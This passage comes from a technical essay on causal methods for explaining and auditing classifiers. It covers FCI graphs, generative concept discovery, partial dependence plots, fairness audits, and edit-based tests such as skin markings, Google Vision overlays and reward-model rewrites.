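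O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer this measure to the average causal effect, which misses influences that leave the average unchanged. In the fraud detector with two evenly split countries, each country has an average effect of zero, but together they provide one bit of information about the verdict, the maximum possible.

The first test used a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. The single causal factor opened and closed the loops that distinguish the digits, while the other seven changed features such as slant and thickness without changing the classification. On pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising a causal factor reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially, while randomising the others hardly affected it. Training had selected the causal factors for their influence on the classifier, so this result confirms that training achieved its aim. The method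 needs the gradient of the classifier's output, which an analyst who sees only the predicted labels doesn't have.

The choice of λ can change the explanation. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only when two conditions hold. A small λ makes both causal factors move the input in nearly the same direction, towards the region where both conditions hold. A larger λ separates the directions, because the generated data must also resemble the real data.

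Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, object that useful concepts are rarely independent. The middle and bottom strokes of an E, for example, occur together because both are part of the letter. When they applied the earlier method to a classifier of the letters A to F, one factor changed the bottom, middle and right strokes, so it was hard to interpret. Their method learns on-off switches for parts of the image and estimates from the data how often they are on together. It found a separate switch for each of the three strokes. Removing the middle stroke turns an E into a C, and removing the bottom stroke turns it into an F.

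Mutual information still equals causal influence for all the switches taken together, but it would not for one switch alone, because observing that switch gives information about the others. Tran and colleagues say they don't aim to learn how the concepts depend on one another, so their method doesn't produce the causal graph among concepts that DiConStruct tries to provide.

### Attribution from a partly directed graph

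Some methods keep named features and accept a graph in which the data leave certain edges undirected. Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin (2024), in *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge*, start from the kind of graph that PC returns and use a partial dependence plot to measure an effect. The plot sets one feature to x in every record, leaves the other inputs v_i unchanged, and averages the predictions of a model f̂:

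(1/n) Σ f̂(x, v_i)

This average estimates the effect of setting the feature to x if the other inputs are a valid set of variables to hold fixed. Whether they are can depend on the causal direction of an undirected edge. In one example, an undirected edge connects the feature X to V₃, which affects the outcome. If X causes V₃, the analyst should hold nothing fixed, because part of X's effect passes through V₃, but if V₃ causes X, the analyst has to hold V₃ fixed.

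An expert may be able to settle the direction, and Hadj Ali and colleagues reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer. They prove that only edges in the group of variables connected to X by undirected edges can matter, and they rank those edges by how much an answer would help. They use f̂ to estimate the effect on a real outcome, so an analyst who wanted to explain a classifier would have to put Ŷ in the graph as the outcome instead.

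*Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a learned causal graph to compute Shapley values. It learns the graph with the PC algorithm, uses it to estimate the effects of each variable's parents, and attributes a prediction to its features based on those estimates. An earlier method, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), needs only a partial causal ordering of the features and separates their direct effects from their indirect ones.

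| Method | Nodes | Source of the graph | Hidden common causes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | Named features, output | FCI | Allowed | Causes, possible causes and non-causes |
| Moreira and colleagues | Named concepts, score | PC, ICA-LiNGAM, NOTEARS or experts | Ruled out by assumption | Equations and attributions for each case |
| Bjøru and colleagues | Named concepts, remainder, image, output | Supplied by the analyst | Ruled out by assumption | Probability that a change suffices |
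| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Unnamed factors, image, output | Fixed in advance | Ruled out by design | Images that change with each factor |
| Tran and colleagues | Unnamed switches and variations, image, output | Fixed in advance | Switches may be correlated, for unmodelled reasons | Images with parts added or removed |
| Hadj Ali and colleagues | Named features, real outcome | Partly directed graph plus expert answers | Ruled out by assumption | Average effect of one feature |
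| *Causal SHAP* | Named features | PC | Ruled out by assumption | Shapley values for each case |

An analyst can assume causal sufficiency for only part of the graph. In the invented clinic, an equation for the output could include fluid, whose edge is visible, and leave out the outline, whose edge is double-headed. Only the effect size for nodules would then depend on that assumption.

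## Causes of the output and causes in the world

An arrow from "fluid" to "pneumonia" could mean that fluid in the lung changes the classifier's output, or that it changes whether the patient has pneumonia. An auditor who sees the arrow might also conclude that the network has learned to recognise fluid. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

### Three readings of one arrow

| Claim | What it implies | Evidence that would support it |
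|---|---|---|
| Fluid changes the output | Draining the lungs would change some verdicts | An experiment on the feature, or a graph that includes Ŷ, if its assumptions hold |
| Fluid changes the true outcome | Draining the lungs would change who has pneumonia | A clinical trial, or an observational study with the true label as its outcome |
| The classifier represents fluid | Some part of the network responds to fluid in particular | Measurements and interventions inside the network |

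A graph over Z and Ŷ can support claims about what causes the classifier's output, but not about what causes the true label. In the hospital whose classifier flags exactly the 500 patients with fluid, draining everyone's lungs would remove all 500 flags, but 500 patients would still have pneumonia. The same holds in general under the process that Sani and colleagues assume, because the true label has no causes in their graph. A feature therefore can't influence the label, however strongly it influences the output.

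The mistake is more tempting when some features, such as a patient's other illnesses, could affect the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) recounts a case from 2015 in which Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict death from pneumonia. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

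In this model, asthma lowers the predicted risk. At the hospital, having asthma may even lower a pneumonia patient's actual risk of death, because it gets the patient into intensive care. But neither claim implies that a patient with asthma would be safe without intensive care, and a doctor would need to know whether such a patient would be safe before using the model to decide whom to admit.

The claim that a classifier represents a feature internally is also separate from the claim that the feature affects its output. In the shapes simulation, the network detected triangles although they never changed its output, so a classifier can represent a feature that has no effect. A feature can also affect the output without being represented. If a classifier measures only the brightness of the lower lungs, fluid will change its output, although the classifier doesn't distinguish fluid from anything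 else that looks bright.

Researchers have to look inside a network to establish what it represents. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, as exact causal discovery on the model's computation graph. Karimi adds that people can't follow billions of nodes, so researchers need to group them into larger, meaningful variables. An analyst who has only Z and Ŷ can't begin this work.

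### A graph of survival on the *Titanic*

In their *Titanic* study, Salgado and colleagues combine the claim about the model with the claim about the world. They want to explain the decisions of machine learning models and offer their merged graph as a global explanation. But the graph's outcome node is whether each passenger actually survived, and the graph doesn't include any model's predictions.

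Salgado and colleagues trained two models, a decision tree with 82% accuracy and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with 84%, but used them only to check the graph. The graph would be the same if they had trained neither, or if the random forest had predicted death for everyone. To explain the random forest, they could have replaced the survival column with the forest's predictions and run FCI again.

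A well-performing model usually relies on features strongly associated with the outcome, whatever their causal role. The graph's agreement with the tree and with the forest's SHAP values therefore doesn't show that the graph explains either model.

The graph has other weaknesses as a claim about survival. Salgado and colleagues divided continuous features such as age at the points that were most informative about survival, then tested for association on the same passengers, which makes the associations look stronger than they are. They say they merge the two FCI graphs by majority voting, but an edge stays if it appears in either graph, so a false edge is kept even if only one graph contains it. The study also lacks a test with a known answer. Data like the shapes images would provide one, as long as the outcome node was the classifier's output.

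They also label each edge "supportive" if the correlation is positive and "opposing" if it is negative. The sign of a correlation can differ from the sign of the effect, as with house prices in one of Zhao and Hastie's examples.

### When a partial dependence plot describes the world

Zhao and Hastie start from a coincidence between two formulas. Let g be a trained model, x a chosen value for one feature, and X_C all the other features. The partial dependence plot shows

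PD(x) = E[g(x, X_C)]

where the average is over the values of X_C in the whole population. Pearl's back-door formula for the effect of the feature on the real outcome Y is

E[Y | do(x)] = E[ m(x, X_C) ], where m(x, x_C) = E[Y | x, x_C]

Both formulas take the same outer average, so if the model has learned the average outcome for every combination of features, g equals m and the formulas give the same number.

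The formula for PD(x) is also the one that Janzing and colleagues used for the effect of typing x into a form. The same number therefore answers a question about the model and, sometimes, a question about the world. For it to answer the question about the world, Zhao and Hastie set three requirements:

1. The model predicts well, so that g is close to the real relationship.
2. The analyst knows enough about the causes to be sure that X_C is a valid set of features to hold fixed. None of these features may be an effect of the feature being studied, and together they must block every path that starts with an arrow into it.
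3. The analyst has a suitable plot. Besides the partial dependence plot, Zhao and Hastie recommend individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for each case instead of one average.

Zhao and Hastie try this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston to study how much people will pay for clean air. They assume that air pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features block all the other paths between pollution and price. The plots suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until its concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

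One analysis uses three algorithms to estimate how acceleration affects fuel economy in data on 398 car models. All three plots show a small effect, but its trend differs between them. Each plot can correctly describe the model it came from, even though they can't all correctly describe the effect in real cars.

The second requirement fails for a house's distance from Boston's employment centres. In the raw data, houses further out cost more. With the other features held fixed, the model predicts higher prices for houses closer in, mainly those very near a centre. Zhao and Hastie suggest that being near a centre is attractive in itself but brings more crime, which lowers prices. If so, crime is an effect of location, and holding it fixed removes part of location's total effect. They interpret the raw trend as the total effect of distance and the model's trend, which has the opposite sign,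 as the direct effect. Labelling an arrow from distance to price with their correlation, as in the *Titanic* graph, would give the wrong sign for the direct effect.

Zhao and Hastie say their causal assumptions rest on their subjective judgement. They also say such plots can suggest hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Features that can change in more than one way

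A world claim and a model claim both assume that changing a feature has a definite result. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show that this can fail when a variable is defined in terms of others. Their hypothetical example is total cholesterol, which combines HDL, a kind that prevents heart disease, with LDL, a kind that causes it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
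|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to "medium" could mean raising HDL alone, which gives a 10% chance of heart disease, or raising LDL alone, which gives an 80% chance. In the example, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. With these frequencies, 48% of the population have heart disease, so the intervention could lower or raise the risk. Among people who naturally have medium cholesterol, the rate is 61%, which matches neither intervention.

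A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the drug in the trial happened to raise HDL, the researchers would report that medium cholesterol is safe, and their data wouldn't show that another drug could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to give the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

"Wing pattern", one of the most stable features for the bird classifier, may be ambiguous in the same way. Stripes can be narrow pale bars or broad dark bands. If the network returns "warbler" for pale bars and "woodpecker" for dark bands, changing a plain wing to a striped one has no single effect on the output. The value "missing" is even stranger, because no change to the bird itself could produce it. A photographer could hide the wing, but that would also hide its shape and colour.

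Ambiguity can also make a "non-cause" verdict wrong. Suppose a radiologist records "opacity" whenever a lung shows fluid or shadowing, without noting which. The two are unrelated, and the classifier flags exactly the patients with fluid. The analyst also records weight loss, which is associated with shadowing but not with fluid. Weight loss and the output are then independent, while both are associated with opacity, so FCI treats opacity as a collider and returns

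weight loss o→ opacity ↔ Ŷ

On the usual reading, changing opacity would not change the output. This is true if a doctor clears the opacity by treating the shadowing, but clearing it by draining the fluid would change the output. Excluding features that determine one another would not prevent this mistake, because fluid and shadowing aren't in the data.

The cholesterol example has the same structure. Spirtes and Scheines add one disease caused by HDL and another caused by LDL, and suppose researchers record both diseases, total cholesterol and heart disease. An algorithm that allows for hidden common causes can rule out an effect for six of the twelve ordered pairs of variables if every intervention is unambiguous. If interventions may be ambiguous, four of these six conclusions become "can't tell".

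Ambiguous interventions are less of a problem for a definite cause. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, at 10%, 30% and 80% for low, medium and high, so it makes no difference which kind of cholesterol changes. The data can show this, because the disease caused by HDL carries no information about heart disease once total cholesterol is known. The algorithm can estimate the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease even when interventions may be ambiguous.

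FCI relies on the same kind of independence when it identifies a definite cause. But Spirtes and Scheines also describe cases where no simple reinterpretation of the algorithm's output is both reliable and informative. In the cases they had examined, the problem could be detected from the data, but they had no general conditions for when such detection is possible.

### The same classifier in another hospital

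Even when an intervention is clear, its effect depends on who the patients are. For the classifier that returns "pneumonia" for either fluid or shadowing, fluid changes the output only in patients without shadowing, so the average causal effect of fluid equals the share of patients without shadowing. That share was 0.50 in the earlier hospital. It would be 0.90 in a clinic where 10% of patients have shadowing, and zero on a ward where every patient has it. FCI would draw no edge between fluid and the output on that ward, although the classifier is the same in all three places.

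The effect also depends on how the images are made. If an old scanner is too coarse to show nodules, they can't influence the output. A sharper scanner might make them visible, and the classifier could start responding to them without anyone having changed it.

Sometimes a person is part of the imaging process. Sani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Julia Winkler and colleagues, who found that violet markings on images of skin significantly affected whether a commercial network classified a lesion as cancerous. Suppose surgeons draw such marks around lesions with irregular borders, and a classifier responds only to the marks:

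irregular border → mark → Ŷ

If nobody records the marks, an edge from irregular border to Ŷ is correct, because a lesion with a smoother border would not have been marked and the output would have changed. But an auditor who concludes that the classifier uses the border itself will be wrong, and the classifier will fail in a clinic where surgeons don't mark the skin.

Adding the mark to the list of features would replace that edge with the chain. The feature list also affects the verdicts. For example, recording the circle made it possible to rule out the triangle. An arrow in the learned graph therefore describes a classifier together with a particular population, imaging process and list of features. An auditor who plans to use the result elsewhere has to check whether any of these will change.

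### Verdicts on discrimination

Sani and colleagues propose using their method to check classifiers for bias. Fairness researchers already use causal graphs to study how much a sensitive attribute, such as race, affects an outcome, and through which paths. Their results can depend heavily on how they obtained the graph.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues compared several causal discovery algorithms on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The variables were race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI drew an arrow from race to reoffending. The arrow was absent from the graphs produced by GES, which searches for the graph that best fits the data, and by SBCN, a method designed for studying fairness. Binkytė and colleagues count any direct effect of race as discrimination,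 so the choice of algorithm can change whether they find it.

The estimated total effect of race ranged from 5 to 12.5 percentage points. If race influences age and sex in the graph, their contribution is part of race's effect, and the estimate is the raw difference between the groups, 12.5 points. If age and sex influence race, they are confounders, and adjusting for them reduces the estimate to 5 points.

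The graph from a single algorithm, PC, could support opposite conclusions about discrimination. PC left the edges between race and age and between race and sex undirected, so Binkytė and colleagues tried the possible directions. They define indirect discrimination as the effect of race through age or sex. This effect was 0.096 against non-white defendants when race influenced both, and 0.064 in favour of non-white defendants when only the edge between race and age was reversed. Both versions fit the independences in the data equally well.

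The edge between age and race isn't very plausible as a causal claim in either direction, since getting older doesn't change a person's race and race doesn't change a person's date of birth. The association more likely reflects who was arrested and entered the records, or differences between the populations. An analyst could rule out the arrow from age to race, but forcing the edge to point the other way would then mean labelling what may be a selection effect as "indirect discrimination".

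Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* when they estimated the effect of gender on death in 299 patients with heart failure, using a graph drawn by an expert and one learned by FCI. FCI's graph had 7 of the 27 connections in the expert's graph and 4 others. The direct effect was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with FCI's, while the indirect effect went from −4.5% to +5.0%.

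The changes of sign are less striking than they look, because the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39% with the expert's graph, and Nagesh and colleagues therefore call those estimates unreliable. The expert's graph isn't a secure standard either, since it came from one person and the medical literature, and it contains cycles. A more informative result is that ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was the only variable that carried an effect of gender in both graphs. With FCI's graph, the contributions of all the other variables counted as confounding.

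A graph can also be accurate overall and still give the wrong verdict. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, the same researchers (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model to propose graphs for Alzheimer's disease from only the names and descriptions of the variables. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The verdict on this effect disagreed with the reference in 12 of 15 runs, including all five runs of the method whose graphs were the most accurate on average. That method usually left out every edge from sex. Missing one edge out of 19 hardly lowers an accuracy score, but here it removes the only path from sex to the test score.

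All of these studies have an outcome in the world, either a crime, a death or a test score. A finding of discrimination in the Florida data would concern how defendants' lives, the police and the courts produce those records, but it would not show that a program for predicting reoffending treats race unfairly. To investigate the program, an auditor would have to add its predictions to the graph, and would still face the same uncertainty about the edges between race, age and sex.

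### Coarse graphs and causal explanations

One defence of learned graphs is that they are meant to be coarse. Karimi argues that even a perfect causal model of the pixels wouldn't help until someone translated it into concepts people use, and that the right level of detail depends on who is asking. An arrow from wing pattern to the output may be enough for someone deciding which photographs to examine next, even if it doesn't show which stripes matter.

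Sani and colleagues similarly defend weak results as a sign that the chosen features and background knowledge were not rich enough. This is a good defence of circles and double-headed edges that FCI draws correctly, but not of false ones, such as those that the choice of X-ray controls could produce. Coarse features also do less harm to positive claims than to negative ones. "Some changes in wing pattern would change the output" can be true whatever kind of stripe is responsible, but "no change in opacity would change the output" is false if even one way of changing opacity has an effect.

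Karimi defends the causal approach more broadly in a position paper, arguing that researchers disagree about how to explain AI systems because they neglect the standard that would settle their disputes, the true causal model of the system. The paper divides requests for explanation into questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while questions about a network's weights concern the model.

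"How can I change my loan rejection?" belongs to the third group, and answering it seems to require both kinds of knowledge. The applicant has to know which entries on the form would change the output and what else would change in reality. For example, paying off a debt might improve one entry but reduce the savings recorded in another.

Karimi offers two theorems in support. The first is that the true causal model is enough to answer all the questions, and the second is that any other model gets at least one wrong. However, the paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model. The second theorem also assumes that the questions can distinguish any two models, which is very close to its conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true model to the best possible classifier, which researchers can approach but seldom reach.

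The paper concedes that causal discovery may be as hard as the problem it is meant to solve, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. It also presents the opposing view that causal models match human reasoning poorly. On this view, people think about objects and forces, and ask questions such as "What if this object hadn't been there?", which are difficult to express with a fixed set of variables.

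For high-stakes decisions, Karimi still expects an imperfect causal model to be more useful than associations alone. Whether it is depends on which part of the model is wrong. In the Florida data, reversing one edge in the graph changed the finding from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour.

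## Testing a feature by changing it

An auditor who can run the classifier may not need to infer a feature's effect from a graph learned from records, because they can test it directly. For example, they can remove the fluid from an X-ray image and check whether the classifier's output changes. Hidden common causes can't distort this comparison, because the auditor, not the patient's illness, determines whether the edited image shows fluid. The comparison also doesn't rely on faithfulness.

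A defender of learned graphs can reply with three premises:

1. Some auditors have only a record of past outputs.
2. Some features can't be edited without changing something else that affects the output.
3. An edit can only test a feature that somebody already suspects.

Sani and colleagues cite a lack of access, since a company may refuse to share a proprietary model. This applies to some audits, but many companies that keep a model's workings secret still let customers run it.

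An auditor has to suspect a feature before testing it by editing, but FCI also examines only features that somebody thought to record, which weakens the argument for using it instead. FCI does screen all the recorded features at once, and a double-headed edge in its graph indicates that a common cause of two variables is missing from the list. By contrast, if a dozen edits all leave the output unchanged, the auditor learns nothing about what would change it.

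Making clean edits is the most serious of the three difficulties, because a bad edit can give a wrong answer that looks like an experimental result.

### Markings on skin and an overlay on a hand

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

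| Images | Benign moles flagged as melanoma | Melanomas flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| Marked | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

The classifier flagged 30% of the lesions without ink and 62% with it, so the average causal effect of the ink in this sample was 0.32. The lesions were the same in both sets, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. The photographs could still have differed in angle or lighting. A second set of unmarked photographs would have shown how much such differences affect the classifier's output, but they seem unlikely to account for 41 extra false alarms.

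Cropping was a less clean edit because it also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture. At least one of these changes probably reduced false alarms, since the cropped images produced only 3, compared with 17 for the unmarked ones. An auditor who had compared only marked and cropped images would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because its training images of melanomas often contained markings. The experiment shows that ink changes the output, but it doesn't test this explanation.

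The other case concerns Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels images. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the service in April 2020 labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". These were two different photographs, so anything that differed between them could explain the labels. A further test used one photograph of a dark-skinned hand, which the service labelled "gun". With a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular". (AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, a later article, gives the new label as "tool".)

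Something about the overlay changed the label of this photograph. It may have been the lighter skin, but a crude overlay can also hide shadows and the edges of the fingers. A blue overlay of the same strength would have helped separate these explanations. One photograph is also not enough to estimate the average effect. Google replied that the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones, and that it had found no evidence of systematic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tested several other images, thought the mislabelling might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias.

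By 6 April, three days after the overlay test, Google had changed the service, and it no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Auditors could no longer try a blue overlay on the old version. Once an owner replaces a system, an auditor has only its recorded outputs, which supports the premise about access even for a service that was open to the public.

### Estimating the effect of a concept from edits

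To go beyond single cases, an analyst can edit many of them and average the changes. If x is a case, x̃ is the same case with only concept C changed, and f is the classifier's score, then the effect of the change on that case is

f(x̃) − f(x)

The average over all cases estimates the concept's average causal effect. Most recent work of this kind uses text because text is easier than photographs for people and language models to edit.

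The early standard benchmark was CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues published in 2022. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and rewrote them to change what they said about the food, service, noise or ambiance, which resulted in 15,089 texts. These edits are only approximations, because nobody can observe the review that the same customer would have written after better service.

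Language models now do most of the rewriting, and they also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, study how this biases estimates for reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. In one test, they asked whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel. It shouldn't. They added typing errors only to reviews that did start with a vowel, then had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each review to start the other way. They also had it rewrite the result back again. One review gave these scores:

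| Version | First word | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the errors without being told to. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the initial vowel appears to cost two points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the two rewrites. With Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives the response y the attribute, Re(y, 0) for one that removes it, and R for the reward, their estimate for a response that starts with the attribute is

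R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

In this example, the estimate from two rewrites is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, so neither has typing errors, and the effect of the unwanted correction cancels out. Across the whole test, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the estimate from one rewrite became more negative.

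The method provably works under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. The first condition can fail because a language model asked to make an answer more helpful will probably lengthen it, and one asked to make it less helpful may shorten it, so the two rewrites would still differ in length. A classifier's yes-or-no verdict will often violate the second condition, because a feature may change the verdict only in borderline cases, and correcting the typing errors can move a case away from the border. It is therefore safer to apply the method to a score than to a verdict.

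In real reward models, length has a much smaller effect when measured with two rewrites than in a simple comparison of long and short answers, which shows a large difference. Researchers had reported that these models favour long answers, but Reber and colleagues suggest that this bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One reward model was designed partly to correct another's preference for length. It improved on that model by less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

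### Paraphrases as a control

Another way to deal with imperfect edits is to measure the effect of an irrelevant edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that every edit is a compound treatment, combining the intended change with incidental changes in wording. The paper therefore compares each edit with a paraphrase that alters about as much of the text but leaves the feature unchanged. Suppose changing a patient's gender in a medical question changes 8% of a language model's answers. If paraphrasing the question also changes 8%, the model is sensitive to wording, and the experiment gives no reason to think it is especially sensitive to gender.

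In the same paper, a clear gender bias remained under this control in a task of predicting people's occupations from their biographies. As a measure of the edit's effect, counting changed answers was much less sensitive than comparing the model's full probabilities for each case before and after the edit.

Edits can also expose an association that isn't causal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines why two Gemma language models that score texts disagree more about some texts than others. Length and style were the strongest observable correlates of the disagreement. For the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps between the two scores, another language model shortened each text to about 69% of its length, or removed hedging and emphasis without changing the length. Shortening changed the size of the gap by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.21), and removing hedging and emphasis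 changed it by 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.15).

Length and those elements of style thus resemble the triangle in the shapes simulation, which was associated with the output but had no effect on it. The intervals still include effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Scoring the unedited texts again closely reproduced the original gaps (correlation 0.93), so random variation between runs doesn't explain the null result.

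### Edits against a known answer

None of these studies can check how close an edit comes to the text that would have existed if the feature had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make this check possible by generating the texts from a causal model they wrote. The model first draws values for concepts such as a job applicant's gender, education and experience, some of which influence others. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, following a randomly chosen template and persona. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts it influences, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and persona. They do the same for medical self-reports and for interviews with nurses about violence at work.

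Changing gender in this way can also change the applicant's education, so the comparison measures a total effect. Reber and colleagues try to keep everything else in the text fixed, so their comparison measures a direct effect. A directed edge in a PAG corresponds to the total effect.

Toker and colleagues then tested how well an analyst could estimate these effects without the causal model's equations. In one approach, a language model edited the original text, with instructions about which concepts to keep fixed and which to let vary. Its average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect. Another approach, matching, looks for a similar existing text with the other value of the concept. The best version of matching had an error of 0.34. It also ordered the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for edits.

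On CEBaB, by contrast, edits by language models had ranked ahead of matching. Toker and colleagues think this is because CEBaB's reference answers are human edits, which language models imitate well. Their own result is a serious warning about edited text, but it doesn't show that observation beats experiment. Matching relies on there being no hidden common causes, and their generated texts have none because the templates, personas and other random inputs are all independent of one another. If the scanner type were missing from hospital records, matching patients on everything else would still show a false effect for the heart's outline.

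The same texts can be used to audit the models. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, responds little to demographic concepts, which they attribute to its developer's efforts to reduce bias. On the job applications, its sensitivity to race was 0.42, below the effect of 0.64 built into the data. But on the interviews about violence, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, above the built-in 0.48 and the highest of the five models. GPT-4o also responded less to symptoms such as headache than the three models trained on the generated data, although a developer would have no reason to suppress responses to symptoms. GPT-4o was not trained on these data, which may explain part of the difference.

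### A graph built by perturbing a forecaster

Edits can also produce a whole graph. Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, do this for models that predict several quantities over time, such as a patient's heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. The method takes a trained predictor and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a recorded series to get its normal predictions.
2. Set one variable to an extreme but plausible value at a single moment, leave everything else in the record unchanged, and run the predictor again.
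3. Measure how much each prediction moves at each later time.
4. Repeat this for every variable, and rank the possible arrows by the largest movement they produce.

If X̂_j,t is the normal prediction for variable j at time t, and X̂⁽ⁱ⁾_j,t is the prediction after the change to variable i, the influence of i on j at time t is

S_i,j,t = | X̂⁽ⁱ⁾_j,t − X̂_j,t |

The time at which this reaches its peak gives the delay on the arrow. To decide how many arrows to keep, Redden and colleagues hide from the predictor every input that a candidate graph treats as irrelevant, and see how much worse its predictions become. They choose the graph with the lowest value of

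Qbic = Σ_j [ n log(MSE_j) + λ k_j log(n) ]

MSE_j is the average squared error for variable j, n is the number of predictions, k_j is the number of arrows into j, and λ sets the penalty for extra arrows.

Redden and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known structure. They applied it to CausalFormer, an existing predictor with its own way of extracting a graph, and it found the arrows about as well as CausalFormer's own extraction did. The median gain in F1, which accounts for both missed and false arrows, was 0.014, which could easily be chance. The method was much better at finding delays, and the median share of correct delays rose by 0.30 across 50 datasets. These scores compare the graph with the process that generated the data, although the method is meant to describe the predictor. If the predictor had learned a false dependence, a graph that correctly included it would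 score lower.

Causal-INSIGHT's graph differs from a PAG in how it is learned and what its arrows mean. A PAG's arrows include indirect influence between readable features, but the variables in Causal-INSIGHT are the predictor's own inputs. Suppose heart rate affects breathing and breathing affects oxygen. Changing the heart rate input leaves the recorded breathing rate unchanged, so the oxygen prediction changes only if the predictor uses heart rate for it directly.

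Causal-INSIGHT's graphs also have no circles or double-headed edges. This is not a problem when the graph describes the predictor, because the analyst sets the inputs. Redden and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes so that the graph can also describe the world. They say that without such assumptions, the graph should be read only as a summary of the model.

Unlike a PAG from ordinary FCI, the method allows feedback loops. But it keeps only the stronger arrow between any two variables, so a loop in which heart rate and breathing influence each other would lose one of its arrows. Changing one variable at a time can also miss joint effects. If the predictor responds when either of two readings is high, and both are already high, lowering only one doesn't change the prediction.

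### Edits that settle a possible cause

Sani and colleagues note that their proposal could use existing methods for learning graphs from a mixture of observational and experimental data. They don't do so themselves, but their shapes simulation can illustrate how it could work. With the horizontal bar unrecorded, FCI returned V o→ Ŷ, so the vertical bar was a possible cause. Suppose the analyst picks half the images at random, erases any vertical bar from them, and records in a new column which images they picked. The classifier returns 1 for none of the picked images and for 36% of the others. Because the analyst picked the images at random, no hidden common cause can explain the difference. If the edits changed nothing else, the vertical bar must be a cause, and the edge becomes V → Ŷ.

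The new column plays the same role as the circle, which made it possible to rule out the triangle. Editing lets the analyst create such a variable when the records don't contain one.

Whether an edit adds or removes a feature affects how easy the result is to see. Erasing vertical bars changes the output for 36% of all images, but drawing them where they are missing changes it for only 5.5%, because few images have a horizontal bar alone. Comparing averages can also hide an effect, as it did for the fraud detector, so it is better to compare each image with its own edited version.

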